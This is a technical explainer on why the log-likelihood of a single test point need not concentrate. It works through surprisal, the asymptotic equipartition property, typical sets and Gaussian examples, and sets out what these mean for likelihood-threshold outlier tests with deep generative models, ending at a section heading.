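# Why the log-likelihood of a single test point does not concentrate, and what this means for likelihood-based outlier tests

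## Likelihood, outliers and the threshold test

Outlier detection means finding observations that do not belong with the rest of the data. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, and factories use it to find defective products. Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, start from Frank Grubbs's definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the other members of its sample. This definition does not specify how to measure deviation. One long-standing approach is to fit a probability model to ordinary data and treat observations that are improbable under the model as suspect.

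For images and text, the model is now usually a deep generative model, a neural network that represents a probability distribution over whole images or texts and can produce new examples from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that photographs of house numbers had a higher likelihood under these models than the CIFAR-10 photographs did. This is puzzling because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*.

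A model can assign a higher likelihood to a kind of image than to its own training data and still never produce such an image. Part of the explanation is what "likely" means for a point with thousands of coordinates.

### Log-likelihood, surprisal and entropy

The log-likelihood of an outcome x is log p(x), the logarithm of the probability of x under the model. Surprisal is the negative of the log-likelihood, so improbable outcomes have high surprisal. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. If a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.9, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Dietterich (2021), in lecture slides on anomaly detection, lists surprisal as an anomaly score under the name "surprise".

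Entropy is the expected surprisal of a draw. For the bent coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Each flip has a surprisal of either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, so 0.47 bits describes only the average over many flips.

Repeated flips of this coin are independent and identically distributed (IID) because no flip affects another and the probability of heads stays at 0.9. Cards dealt from one pack without replacement are not independent. Flips that alternate between two differently bent coins are independent but not identically distributed. The probabilities of independent draws multiply, so their surprisals add. For example, the sequence heads, heads, tails has a surprisal of 0.15 + 0.15 + 3.32, or about 3.6 bits.

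For a continuous quantity, any exact value has probability zero, so the model gives a density, which must be integrated over a region to get a probability. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 metres has a density of 2 per metre everywhere in that range, which is larger than any probability can be, and its surprisal is minus one bit. Changing only the unit, from metres to centimetres, gives a density of 0.02 per centimetre and a surprisal of 5.6 bits.

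One region can also have a higher density than another but a lower probability. Suppose a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has a density of 1,000 on a sliver of length 0.00001 and roughly 0.99 everywhere else. Points in the sliver have a log-density about ten bits higher than all other points, but the sliver holds only one hundredth of the probability, so on average 99 draws in 100 fall outside it. Points with high likelihood can therefore be rare among samples, and the behaviour of the CIFAR-10 models involves no contradiction, although this example does not explain why that behaviour arises with real images.

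Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some models assign these values a true probability, while others treat them as continuous and assign a density. Nalisnick and colleagues added a little random noise to the pixel values during training, which brings the density closer to a probability for the small cell around each stored value. They call the result a "log-likelihood" even when the image comes from a data set unlike the training data. Results for images often appear in bits per dimension, the surprisal in bits divided by the number of coordinates. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 256 values would give every image exactly 8 bits per dimension.

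### Where the likelihood comes from

Four families of deep generative model yield a likelihood, or a bound on it.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN for images and most large language models for text, predict one coordinate at a time from those before it. If a point x has coordinates c₁ to c_d, its log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the successive predictions:

log p(x) = log p(c₁) + log p(c₂ | c₁) + … + log p(c_d | c₁, …, c_(d−1))

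This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact.

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to map x to a point z = f(x) in a space where the density is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of x is log p(z) plus the logarithm of the absolute determinant of f's matrix of derivatives. This second term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

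A variational autoencoder generates an image from a short hidden code. Calculating an image's exact likelihood would mean averaging over all possible codes, which would take too much computation. Instead, a second network generates plausible codes for the image, which the model uses to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step. Summing a loss term over the steps gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. An alternative formulation replaces the random steps with a differential equation and gives a numerical estimate of the likelihood itself, much as in a flow.

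Generative adversarial networks, a fifth well-known family, are absent from this kind of experiment because nobody has a satisfactory way to evaluate their likelihood.

The experiments reuse a small stock of public image sets. Each colour pixel contributes three coordinates, one each for red, green and blue.

| Image set | Contents | Coordinates per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
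| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes of objects, animals, people and scenes | 3,072 |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | 3,072 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Varies with scaling; 3,072 at CIFAR size |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288; 3,072 at CIFAR size |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey tones | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags in grey tones | 784 |
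| NotMNIST | Letters A to J in many typefaces | 784 |

A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another with the same number of coordinates. The best-known pairing is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and FashionMNIST against MNIST is the greyscale equivalent.

### Inliers, outliers and errors

Such an experiment labels each point by its source. An inlier is drawn from the distribution that supplied the training data, and an outlier is drawn from another distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, a new CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog is an inlier and a photograph of a house number is an outlier, regardless of their likelihoods.

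Other writers use the words differently. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a distribution of cats, for which some authors would call a dog an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed an outlier, and a newly created breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because they consider the methods for finding all three essentially the same. The difference between the dog and the rare cat still matters when judging a test, because the rare cat comes from the cat distribution and flagging it is therefore an error.

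That error is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of inliers that a test flags. Suppose three inliers have surprisals of 2, 3 and 5 bits, two outliers have surprisals of 4 and 6 bits, and the test flags anything above 4.5 bits. It flags one of the three inliers, a false positive rate of 33%, and one of the two outliers. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 bits catches both outliers at the same false positive rate.

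To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting half. The example contains six pairs of one outlier and one inlier, and the outlier has the higher surprisal in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the outliers instead had surprisals of 1 and 2.5 bits, the outlier would have the higher surprisal in only one of the six pairs, and the AUROC would be 0.17. Images of house numbers likewise tend to have lower surprisal than CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would fix the ranking for those outliers, but a tester would need to know in advance which outliers to expect.

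### Bishop's threshold rule

The simplest likelihood test predates deep generative models by decades. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) asked when an industrial user could rely on a trained neural network. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data are a likely source of wrong outputs, so he devised a quantitative measure of novelty and tried it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

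In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe the rule that x is an inlier if p(x) is above a threshold λ, and an outlier otherwise. One can set λ so that the inlier region holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. In practice, one computes the log-likelihoods of, say, 1,000 ordinary images kept out of training and sets the threshold so that the lowest 50 fall below it. The test is one-sided, since a point can fail only if its likelihood is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues list several other works from the 1990s that threshold the density in the same way, and they knew of no earlier work in this line that flagged a point because its density was abnormally high.

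The rule has several advantages. It needs no examples of outliers, which helps when they are scarce or expensive. Hodge and Austin note, for example, that nobody wants to sabotage an aircraft engine to collect data on broken ones. The rule also suits Bishop's purpose, because a classifier has probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to make reliable decisions there. Training appears to help too, because fitting a generative model raises the average log-likelihood of the training data. Since the total probability is fixed at one, raising the density around those data must lower it elsewhere.

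Bishop's rule also has a geometrical justification. Of all the regions that hold 95% of the probability, the region above a density threshold has the smallest volume. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Ruff and colleagues call the premise that ordinary data fit into a small region of this kind the "concentration assumption". This assumption concerns volume in the data space and does not imply that the log-likelihoods of ordinary points lie close together, which is a separate property also called concentration. If outliers are spread evenly over the whole space, the smallest inlier region lets in the fewest of them, so Bishop's rule is the best available test. The standard result on testing between two known distributions supports the same conclusion. The best test compares p(x) with the outliers' density q(x), and where q is flat, the comparison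 depends only on p(x).

The 95% setting controls only the false positive rate. Whether the test catches outliers depends on where they fall. Le Lan and Dinh stress that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. A test that flagged only the narrow band around the Gaussian's peak, between −0.063 and 0.063, would still have a false positive rate of 5%. The false positive rate therefore gives no reason to prefer flagging the tails, though flagging the peak looks absurd in one dimension because one imagines outliers far from it. Real outliers need not be evenly spread. Images of house numbers occupy a particular part of image space, where the CIFAR-10 models assign high density.

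### Test points and coordinates

Arguments about likelihood tests involve two counts. The number of test points, M, is the number of whole items being judged, all assumed to come from one source. The number of coordinates, d, is the number of values in each item. A CIFAR-10 photograph judged alone has M = 1 and d = 3,072, and a hundred such photographs judged together have M = 100 and the same d. An essay of 2,000 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) is one test point with 2,000 coordinates.

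The two counts are easy to mix up because both produce a sum of logarithms. The log-likelihood of a batch of M independent points is the sum of M log-likelihoods, one for each point, while the log-likelihood of a single point is a sum of d terms, by the chain rule given above for autoregressive models. If the points are IID, so are the terms of the batch sum, however complicated each image is. The terms within one image are not generally IID, because each depends on the coordinates before it, and a patch of clear sky is much easier to predict than a patch of fur.

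The number of inputs tested together, M, also determines what a test can be used for. A filter that must accept or reject each input as it arrives uses M = 1. A batch test suits cases such as a change of camera, where many consecutive items share one source, but a single outlier among 99 ordinary images violates the assumption that the whole batch does.

The literature switches between counting points and counting coordinates, sometimes within a page. Nalisnick and colleagues define the typical set as the set of sequences of N whole points whose average surprisal is close to the entropy, and the theorem they cite about it requires N to be large. Yet they illustrate it with a single draw from a high-dimensional Gaussian, so N = 1. They explain in a footnote that when the likelihood splits into a separate factor for each coordinate, the definition can be applied to the d coordinates of one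 point instead of to N points. That works for their Gaussian, whose coordinates are IID, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so the photograph's 3,072 values are not 3,072 independent draws.

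## Why the log-probability of an IID sequence concentrates

The surprisal (negative log-probability) of an IID sequence is a sum of independent terms. Some terms are above their average and others below it, and over a long sequence most of these differences cancel. The difference between the total and its expected value is therefore small relative to the length of the sequence. This is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal.

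### Adding independent surprisals

The surprisal of each draw has the same expected value, the entropy H, so the sum of the surprisals of n draws has expected value nH. Each surprisal also has the same variance V, called the varentropy, which is the expected squared difference between the surprisal of a draw and the entropy. According to *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015), the varentropy is zero only if the source always produces the same outcome or makes all its outcomes equally probable. For example, with a fair coin, every sequence of n tosses has a surprisal of exactly n bits.

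The variance of the total surprisal is the expected square of the sum of the n differences from H. Expanding this square gives the squares of the n differences, each with expected value V, and products of differences from separate draws. These products have expected value zero because the draws are independent. The variance is therefore nV, and the standard deviation is √(nV). A sequence 100 times as long has 100 times the expected surprisal but only 10 times the standard deviation.

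If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, heads has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and tails 2 bits, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. The surprisal of heads is 0.396 bits below this average and that of tails is 1.189 bits above it, so the varentropy is 0.75 × 0.396² + 0.25 × 1.189² = 0.471 squared bits.

| Tosses | Mean surprisal (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Surprisal of all heads (bits) | Standard deviations from all heads to the mean |
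|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.98 | 2.75 | 21% | 6.64 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 8.5% | 41.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 811 | 22 | 2.7% | 415 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 8,113 | 69 | 0.8% | 4,150 | 58 |

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, all heads is the most probable single sequence at every length. With 16 tosses, it is 81 times as probable as any particular sequence of 12 heads and 4 tails. But there are 1,820 sequences with 12 heads and 4 tails, and their total probability is 22.5%, compared with 1% for all heads. As the number of tosses n increases, the gap between the log-probability of all heads and the mean log-probability grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The probability of all heads falls from 1% for 16 tosses to 2 to the power of −4,150 for 10,000 tosses.

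### The asymptotic equipartition property

Chebyshev's inequality turns a standard deviation into a limit on a probability. Suppose a quantity lies at least k standard deviations from its mean with probability q. Those outcomes alone contribute at least qk² times the variance to the variance, so q cannot exceed 1/k². For the surprisal per draw to miss H by ε, the total must miss nH by nε, which is nε/√(nV) standard deviations. Hence

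P( |surprisal/n − H| ≥ ε ) ≤ V/(nε²)

For any fixed ε, the right-hand side falls to zero as n grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property (AEP) for IID sequences. After 10,000 tosses of the coin, the probability that the surprisal per toss differs from the entropy by 0.05 bits or more is at most 1.9%. For 16 tosses the bound is 11.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

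Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, stated the result by dividing all long sequences into two classes. If the sequences are long enough, the total probability of the first class is arbitrarily small, and every sequence in the second has a surprisal per symbol arbitrarily close to H.

The derivation requires the probabilities to come from the same distribution as the draws. If tosses of a fair coin are scored with the probabilities of the 3-in-4 coin, their surprisal per toss still concentrates, but around 1.21 bits instead of 0.811.

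Nearly all the sequences that occur have about the same log-probability relative to n. Their probabilities can still differ greatly, so the name "equipartition", which means division into equal parts, can mislead. The standard deviation of the total surprisal grows with n. At 10,000 tosses, a sequence one standard deviation above the mean surprisal is less probable than one at the mean by a factor of about 2⁶⁹ (more than 10²⁰).

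### The typical set

For a chosen margin ε, the typical set contains the sequences of length n whose surprisal per draw is within ε of the entropy H. With surprisal in bits, these are the sequences whose probabilities lie between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)). The AEP implies that the probability of this set approaches one as n grows.

The bounds on each member's probability also bound the number of members. Since every member has probability at least 2^(−n(H+ε)) and the total cannot exceed one, the set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. If the set has total probability 1 − δ, it has at least (1 − δ) × 2^(n(H−ε)) members, because no member has probability above 2^(−n(H−ε)).

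For 10,000 tosses and a margin of 0.05 bits, the typical set holds at least 98.1% of the probability and has between roughly 2^7,613 and 2^8,613 members. There are 2^10,000 possible sequences, so the set contains at most one in 2^1,387 of them. This makes the theorem useful for data compression, the problem Shannon was working on. A code that gives each typical sequence its own label needs labels of about 8,613 bits instead of 10,000, and it fails on less than 2% of the sequences that occur.

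For short sequences, the typical set can leave out much of the probability. With 16 tosses and a margin of 0.1 bits, it consists of the sequences with 11, 12 or 13 heads, which make up 10% of all sequences and hold 61% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set at every length if the margin is below 0.396 bits. Twelve heads followed by four tails is inside the 16-toss set despite its orderly pattern, because membership depends only on the sequence's probability, which for a coin depends only on the number of heads.

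We can also collect sequences from most to least probable, starting with all heads, until their total probability reaches some share q. This collection is the discrete equivalent of the high-density region in Bishop's threshold rule. Shannon proved that the logarithm of the collection's size, divided by n, tends to H for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The number of sequences needed to cover half of the probability therefore grows at the same exponential rate as the number needed to cover 99%. The typical set also grows at this rate, up to the margin ε.

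So for long sequences, two different sets each contain nearly all the probability and have similar sizes on this logarithmic scale. Only one of them includes the all-heads sequence and its near neighbours. Those sequences are so few, and their total probability so small, that including them barely changes a set's probability or its logarithmic size. The AEP alone therefore does not determine whether an outlier test should flag them.

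### The Gaussian shell

The same calculation works for densities. For a standard Gaussian with d independent coordinates, the surprisal of a point x in nats is

−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2π) + |x|²/2

where |x| is the distance of x from the origin. Only the second term varies from point to point. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, use this link between surprisal and distance to introduce concentration. The squared distance is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Halving it gives the surprisal a standard deviation of √(d/2) nats.

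Draws therefore lie near a sphere of radius √d. For d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, the radius is 55.4 and the standard deviation of a draw's distance from the origin is about 0.7. The typical set is a thin shell around this sphere.

The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is d/2 nats above its mean. With 3,072 coordinates, this difference is 1,536 nats. The standard deviation is 39 nats, so the log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the mean, and draws do not land near the origin.

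This happens because very little of the volume lies near the origin. A ball with half the radius of the shell has only 2^(−3,072), or about 10^(−925), of the volume of the ball that the shell encloses. The density at the origin is e^1,536, or about 10^667, times the density on the shell, which is far too little to make up for the smaller volume. Even if the inner ball had the density of the origin throughout, it would hold less than 10^(−257) of the probability.

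Chebyshev's inequality understates how tight this concentration is. For d = 3,072, it gives the squared distance at most a 6.5% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 10%. An exponential inequality that Fradelizi and colleagues give for the Gaussian lowers this bound to 0.07%, because it uses the whole distribution of each squared coordinate rather than only the variance.

A change of units alters the surprisal of every point but not the spread of the surprisal. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, point out that the difference between a point's surprisal and the entropy has the same distribution after any shift, rotation, stretch or other invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change can turn a standard Gaussian into one with strongly correlated coordinates. As long as no coordinate is an exact linear function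 of the others, the standard deviation of the surprisal remains √(d/2) nats and the log-density at the mode remains d/2 nats above the mean log-density. The surprisal can therefore concentrate even when the coordinates are dependent, and two families of theorems give conditions under which it does.

### Stationary ergodic sources

When symbols depend on one another, the chain rule still lets us write the surprisal of a sequence as a sum of conditional surprisals, one per symbol. But the covariances between these terms, which are zero under independence, can now be nonzero and affect the variance. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem replaces the IID assumption with two weaker conditions, that the source is stationary and ergodic.

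The source must be stationary, meaning that a stretch of consecutive symbols has the same joint distribution wherever it begins. It must also be ergodic, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) define in *Information Theory* to mean that every event unaffected by shifting the sequence has probability zero or one. Shannon said less formally that every sequence from the source has the same statistical properties, except for a set of sequences with probability zero. The frequencies of letters and letter pairs in one infinite sequence then equal their probabilities.

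An IID source is both stationary and ergodic. A source that picks one of two coins with different biases at random, then tosses only that coin, is stationary but not ergodic. Shifting the sequence does not change the long-run share of heads, but that share depends on which coin was picked.

The entropy rate is the limit, as n grows, of the entropy of n symbols divided by n. For a stationary source, it is also the limit of the conditional entropy of the next symbol as the number of known preceding symbols grows. By the theorem, the surprisal per symbol of a stationary ergodic source of discrete symbols converges to the entropy rate. A typical set then exists with the same properties as before, with the entropy rate in place of H.

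Dependent symbols can still have independent surprisals. Suppose a source produces zeros and ones, repeating its last symbol with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. Neighbouring symbols are strongly dependent, but the repeats and switches are IID, like flips of the earlier coin that lands heads 9 times in 10. The surprisal per symbol therefore converges to that coin's entropy, 0.47 bits.

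More generally, if each symbol depends only on the m symbols before it, every conditional surprisal after the first m is the same function of m + 1 consecutive symbols. The ergodic theorem, which extends the law of large numbers to stationary ergodic sequences, implies that the average of this function along one sequence converges to its expected value, the conditional entropy. The proof for a source with unlimited memory approximates it by a source in which each symbol depends only on the previous m, then lets m grow.

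Polyanskiy and Wu credit Shannon with the proof for stationary ergodic Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current state. He showed that the average negative log-probability per symbol converges in probability to the entropy rate, meaning that the chance of a difference larger than any fixed amount falls to zero as the sequence grows. McMillan extended this to all stationary ergodic sources and showed that the expected size of the difference also falls to zero. Breiman proved that the average along a single infinite sequence converges with probability one. For continuous variables, Bobkov and Madiman attribute the definitive version to Barron and Orey, who worked independently.

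The theorem describes the limit as the sequence grows, but gives no rate of convergence. For some sources, the surprisal per symbol may still be far from the entropy rate after a million symbols. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012) proves a more specific result under stronger conditions. If a Markov chain can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period, the varentropy of n symbols, divided by n, tends to a constant. If that constant is not zero, the standard deviation of the total surprisal grows as √n, as it does for the coin.

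### Log-concave densities

The other family of theorems applies directly to a single point with a fixed number of coordinates, but requires the density to be log-concave. This means that between any two points, the log-density never falls below the straight line joining its values at those points. Gaussian densities and uniform densities on a cube or a ball are log-concave, but a density with two peaks and a valley between them is not.

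Bobkov and Madiman proved that for every log-concave density in d dimensions, the surprisal differs from the entropy by t√d nats or more with probability at most 2e^(−t/16). For t up to 2√d, the probability is also at most 3e^(−t²/16). These bounds hold for any finite d, even if the coordinates are dependent or have different distributions. They also imply that the AEP holds for a process whose joint densities are log-concave and whose entropy rate exists, even if the process is non-stationary.

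Fradelizi and colleagues gave a short proof that the varentropy of a log-concave density f is at most d, a sharper result that Nguyen and Wang had each reached in their doctoral theses. Their proof treats the integral of f^α as a function of α. The second derivative of its logarithm at α = 1 is the varentropy V. When f is log-concave, multiplying the integral by α^d gives a log-concave function of α, so the second derivative of that function's logarithm cannot be positive. At α = 1 this second derivative is V − d, so V ≤ d.

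The standard deviation of the surprisal is therefore at most √d nats, or 55 nats for d = 3,072. The exponential bounds also improved. The 2011 inequality guarantees that 99% of draws have a surprisal within about 530 nats of the entropy, and the 2015 inequality reduces this distance to about 185 nats. For the Gaussian, 99% of draws are actually within about 100 nats.

The limit on the varentropy is the best possible, because d independent coordinates with the exponential density e^(−x) attain it. Fradelizi and colleagues also show that the peak log-density of a log-concave distribution is at most d nats above the mean log-density. The exponential example attains this limit too. For d = 3,072, its peak is 3,072 nats above the mean, twice the distance for the Gaussian. For a uniform density on a cube the distance is zero, since all points have the same log-likelihood. Log-concavity guarantees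 that the log-likelihoods of draws lie in a band that is narrow relative to d, but this band can be anywhere from zero to d nats below the peak. For densities in general, Bobkov and Madiman see no reason for the log-likelihood to concentrate.

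## Why the log-likelihood of one test point need not concentrate

Under the asymptotic equipartition property (AEP), the average surprisal of n independent draws from one distribution approaches the entropy only as n grows. A photograph in an outlier test is a single draw from a distribution over photographs, so n = 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, its surprisal differs from the entropy by ε or more with probability at most V/ε², where V is the varentropy, the variance of the surprisal over whole photographs.

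The photograph's 3,072 coordinates do not by themselves make this bound small, because V can grow with the number of coordinates d. If V is proportional to d, as it is for the standard Gaussian, the standard deviation of the surprisal is proportional to √d, so it shrinks relative to d as d grows. But if V is proportional to d², the standard deviation is proportional to d, and the surprisal per coordinate still varies between ordinary photographs however large d is.

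For a batch of M independent photographs, n = M, so the average surprisal has variance V/M, which shrinks as the batch grows even if V is very large. With a single photograph there is only one draw and nothing to average over, so any concentration must come from within the photograph.

### The typical set of single points

When n = 1, the typical set is the set of points whose surprisal lies within ε of the entropy. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), a blog post for users of the statistics software Stan, works through this case for a standard Gaussian with ten coordinates. The entropy is 14.19 nats. The surprisal at the mode, the point of highest density, is 9.19 nats, exactly 5 nats lower.

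In ten dimensions, a margin of 1 nat around the entropy covers 34% of draws, 3 nats covers 85%, and 5 nats covers 97%. Covering 99% requires a margin of about 6.6 nats, which is wide enough to include the mode in the typical set. The familiar picture of the typical set as a shell with an empty centre is therefore wrong in ten dimensions at this level of coverage. It is accurate in 100 dimensions, where the mode is 50 nats from the entropy and the standard deviation of the surprisal is only 7 nats.

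So for a single draw, we can always reach 99% coverage by widening the margin, but the AEP does not limit how wide the margin must be or which other points fall within it.

The post also disputes the idea that the typical set is the same in all coordinate systems. A nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term to the log-density that varies from point to point. If we replace each coordinate of the ten-dimensional Gaussian by its exponential, the standard deviation of the surprisal rises from 2.2 to 3.9 nats, and different points fall within the margin. The spread of a log-density therefore depends on both the distribution and the coordinates. True probabilities, such as those of stored image files, do not have this problem, because relabelling the outcomes does not change them.

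A large number of coordinates makes the log-likelihood of a single image concentrate only if the coordinates' surprisals average out in the same way for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues, however, count coordinates instead of draws for their Gaussian, and they think the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image are alone enough to suspect something like the Gaussian shell.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, are more cautious. They note that several papers apply the term "typical set" to general distributions, such as the distribution of natural images, but they know of concentration results only for log-concave densities and stationary ergodic processes, which do not cover the general distributions that arise in practice. These results give sufficient conditions, so the log-likelihood might still concentrate for a distribution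 that doesn't meet them, but a small change to the Gaussian can produce a distribution for which it does not.

### A Gaussian with two scales

Suppose each test point is a patch of noise, made by drawing 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values and multiplying them all by a scale s. For each patch, s is either 1/2 or 2 with equal probability. The faint patches (s = 1/2) lie near a sphere of radius 27.7 around the origin, and the strong ones (s = 2) lie near a sphere of radius 110.9.

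The density of a point is the average of two Gaussian densities, one for each scale. On either sphere, the density for the other scale is negligible, so the surprisal of a draw in nats is very nearly

−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2π) + d log s + |x/s|²/2 + log 2

The term |x/s|²/2 has the same distribution as for the standard Gaussian, with mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2), or 39 nats. The term d log s is −2,129 nats for a faint patch and +2,129 nats for a strong one. The surprisals therefore fall into two groups, each with a standard deviation of about 39 nats and centered 2,129 nats from the overall mean.

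The mean of the surprisal is still the entropy of the source, but it lies 54 standard deviations from the centre of either group. In practice no draw comes near it, which is a problem for a two-sided test that flags points far from the average. The two groups are centred exactly 1 bit per coordinate below and above the entropy, whatever d is.

| Coordinates | Standard deviation for one scale (nats) | The same, in bits per coordinate | Distance of each group from the mean for two scales (nats) | The same, in bits per coordinate |
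|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.10 | 69 | 1 |
| 3,072 | 39 | 0.018 | 2,129 | 1 |
| 12,288 | 78 | 0.009 | 8,517 | 1 |

This source is ordinary in most other ways. Its density has a single peak, at the origin. Its coordinates all have the same distribution and no two are correlated, so checking the covariance matrix would not reveal their dependence. The coordinates form a stationary sequence, but not an ergodic one, because the scale stays fixed throughout a patch, like the choice of coin in the earlier two-coin source. The density is also not log-concave, because its logarithm falls steeply at first and then more gently along a line from the origin.

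The dependence appears in the squared coordinates, where every pair has a correlation of 0.18 because a strong patch tends to make both values large. The variance of |x|² is the sum of the 3,072 variances of these squared coordinates and about 9.4 million covariances between them. The covariances would be zero for an IID sequence, but with even a weak correlation across all the pairs, they outweigh the variances, and the total grows as d² instead of d.

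The strong patches have a density 2^6,144 times lower than the other group, but the two groups are equally common because the strong patches occupy a volume larger by the same factor. Stretching a region by a factor of 4 in each of 3,072 directions multiplies its volume by 4^3,072, which equals 2^6,144.

Frequency, by contrast, has little effect on the log-likelihood. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) derives this for a mixture of uniform distributions. If a class of items has frequency f and characteristic size r, so that its volume is about r^d, the surprisal of its members is d log r − log f. Only the size term is multiplied by the dimension d. If just one patch in 1,000 were faint, the surprisal of a faint patch would rise by 6.2 nats, whereas the groups differ by 4,259 nats.

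### Conditional entropies and the martingale term

The chain rule shows how such a spread arises in general. Let u_t be the surprisal of coordinate t given the coordinates before it, and let h_t be the conditional entropy, the expected value of u_t given those same coordinates. Then

−log p(x) = (h₁ + … + h_d) + ((u₁ − h₁) + … + (u_d − h_d))

The sum of the conditional entropies measures how hard this particular item was to predict, coordinate by coordinate. In the chain rule, each term of the remaining sum is the amount by which a coordinate was more or less surprising than expected. This running sum is a martingale, which means that its next change has expected value zero whatever has happened so far. A gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets are also a martingale, even if the gambler chooses each stake based on earlier results.

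The steps of a martingale can depend on one another, but the product of two different steps has expected value zero. This is because, given the coordinates before the later step, the earlier step is fixed and the later one has mean zero. The variance of the martingale term is therefore the sum of the d expected conditional variances, as if the coordinates were independent. If no conditional variance exceeds v, the standard deviation of the martingale term is at most √(vd).

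For a stored image, the standard deviation of each coordinate's conditional surprisal is always bounded. If a coordinate has 256 possible values, the standard deviation is at most 8 bits, whatever the distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such coordinates, so the standard deviation of its martingale term is at most 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 bits, or 0.14 bits per dimension.

The conditional entropies do not cancel in this way. Each one can be anywhere from 0 to 8 bits, depending on the preceding coordinates, which differ between images. If the early coordinates show that all the later ones will be easy to predict, the reductions in entropy add up over the whole image, so the sums for two images can differ by an amount proportional to d.

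In the two-scale Gaussian, about ten coordinates are usually enough to tell a faint patch from a strong one. After that, each coordinate has a conditional entropy of 1.05 bits in a faint patch and 3.05 bits in a strong one. This difference of 2 bits per coordinate separates the two groups. The martingale term accounts for the width of 39 nats within each group.

The earlier source that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 has no such spread, because its conditional entropy is the same after a zero as after a one. In other stationary ergodic sources, the conditional entropy varies from position to position, but its average over a long sequence approaches the same limit for almost every sequence. Persistent differences in predictability between items prevent concentration.

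The split depends on the order in which we read the coordinates, but the total does not. At the extreme, we can treat a whole photograph as one coordinate with an enormous number of possible values. Its conditional entropy is then the entropy of the distribution, which is constant, so all the variation is in a single martingale step with variance V, as in the case n = 1. Splitting the photograph into coordinates limits the size of each step, but the conditional entropies then vary between photographs.

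Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, use the same decomposition to prove an AEP for language models. They assume that every token a model can produce has a probability above some fixed minimum, such as 10^(−10), but do not assume stationarity. As a text generated by the model grows longer, the difference between its surprisal per token and the average conditional entropy of its tokens tends to zero.

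This AEP differs from Shannon's in its reference value, the average conditional entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues stress that this quantity is random and varies between generated texts. Only its expected value equals the entropy of the text distribution divided by the number of tokens. A text made of stock phrases and a text made of random serial numbers can each have a surprisal close to the sum of its own conditional entropies, even if the two surprisals are far apart. The result does not establish whether the reference values of different texts cluster around one number.

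Mudireddy and colleagues also give a Chebyshev bound that uses the conditional variances along one particular text. Their argument, which they describe as informal, compares the model with an auxiliary model that draws each token independently from the original model's conditional distributions along that text. The √(vd) bound above does not need the auxiliary model, because it averages over texts and uses only the fact that each step has expected value zero.

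### How widely the log-likelihoods of photographs vary

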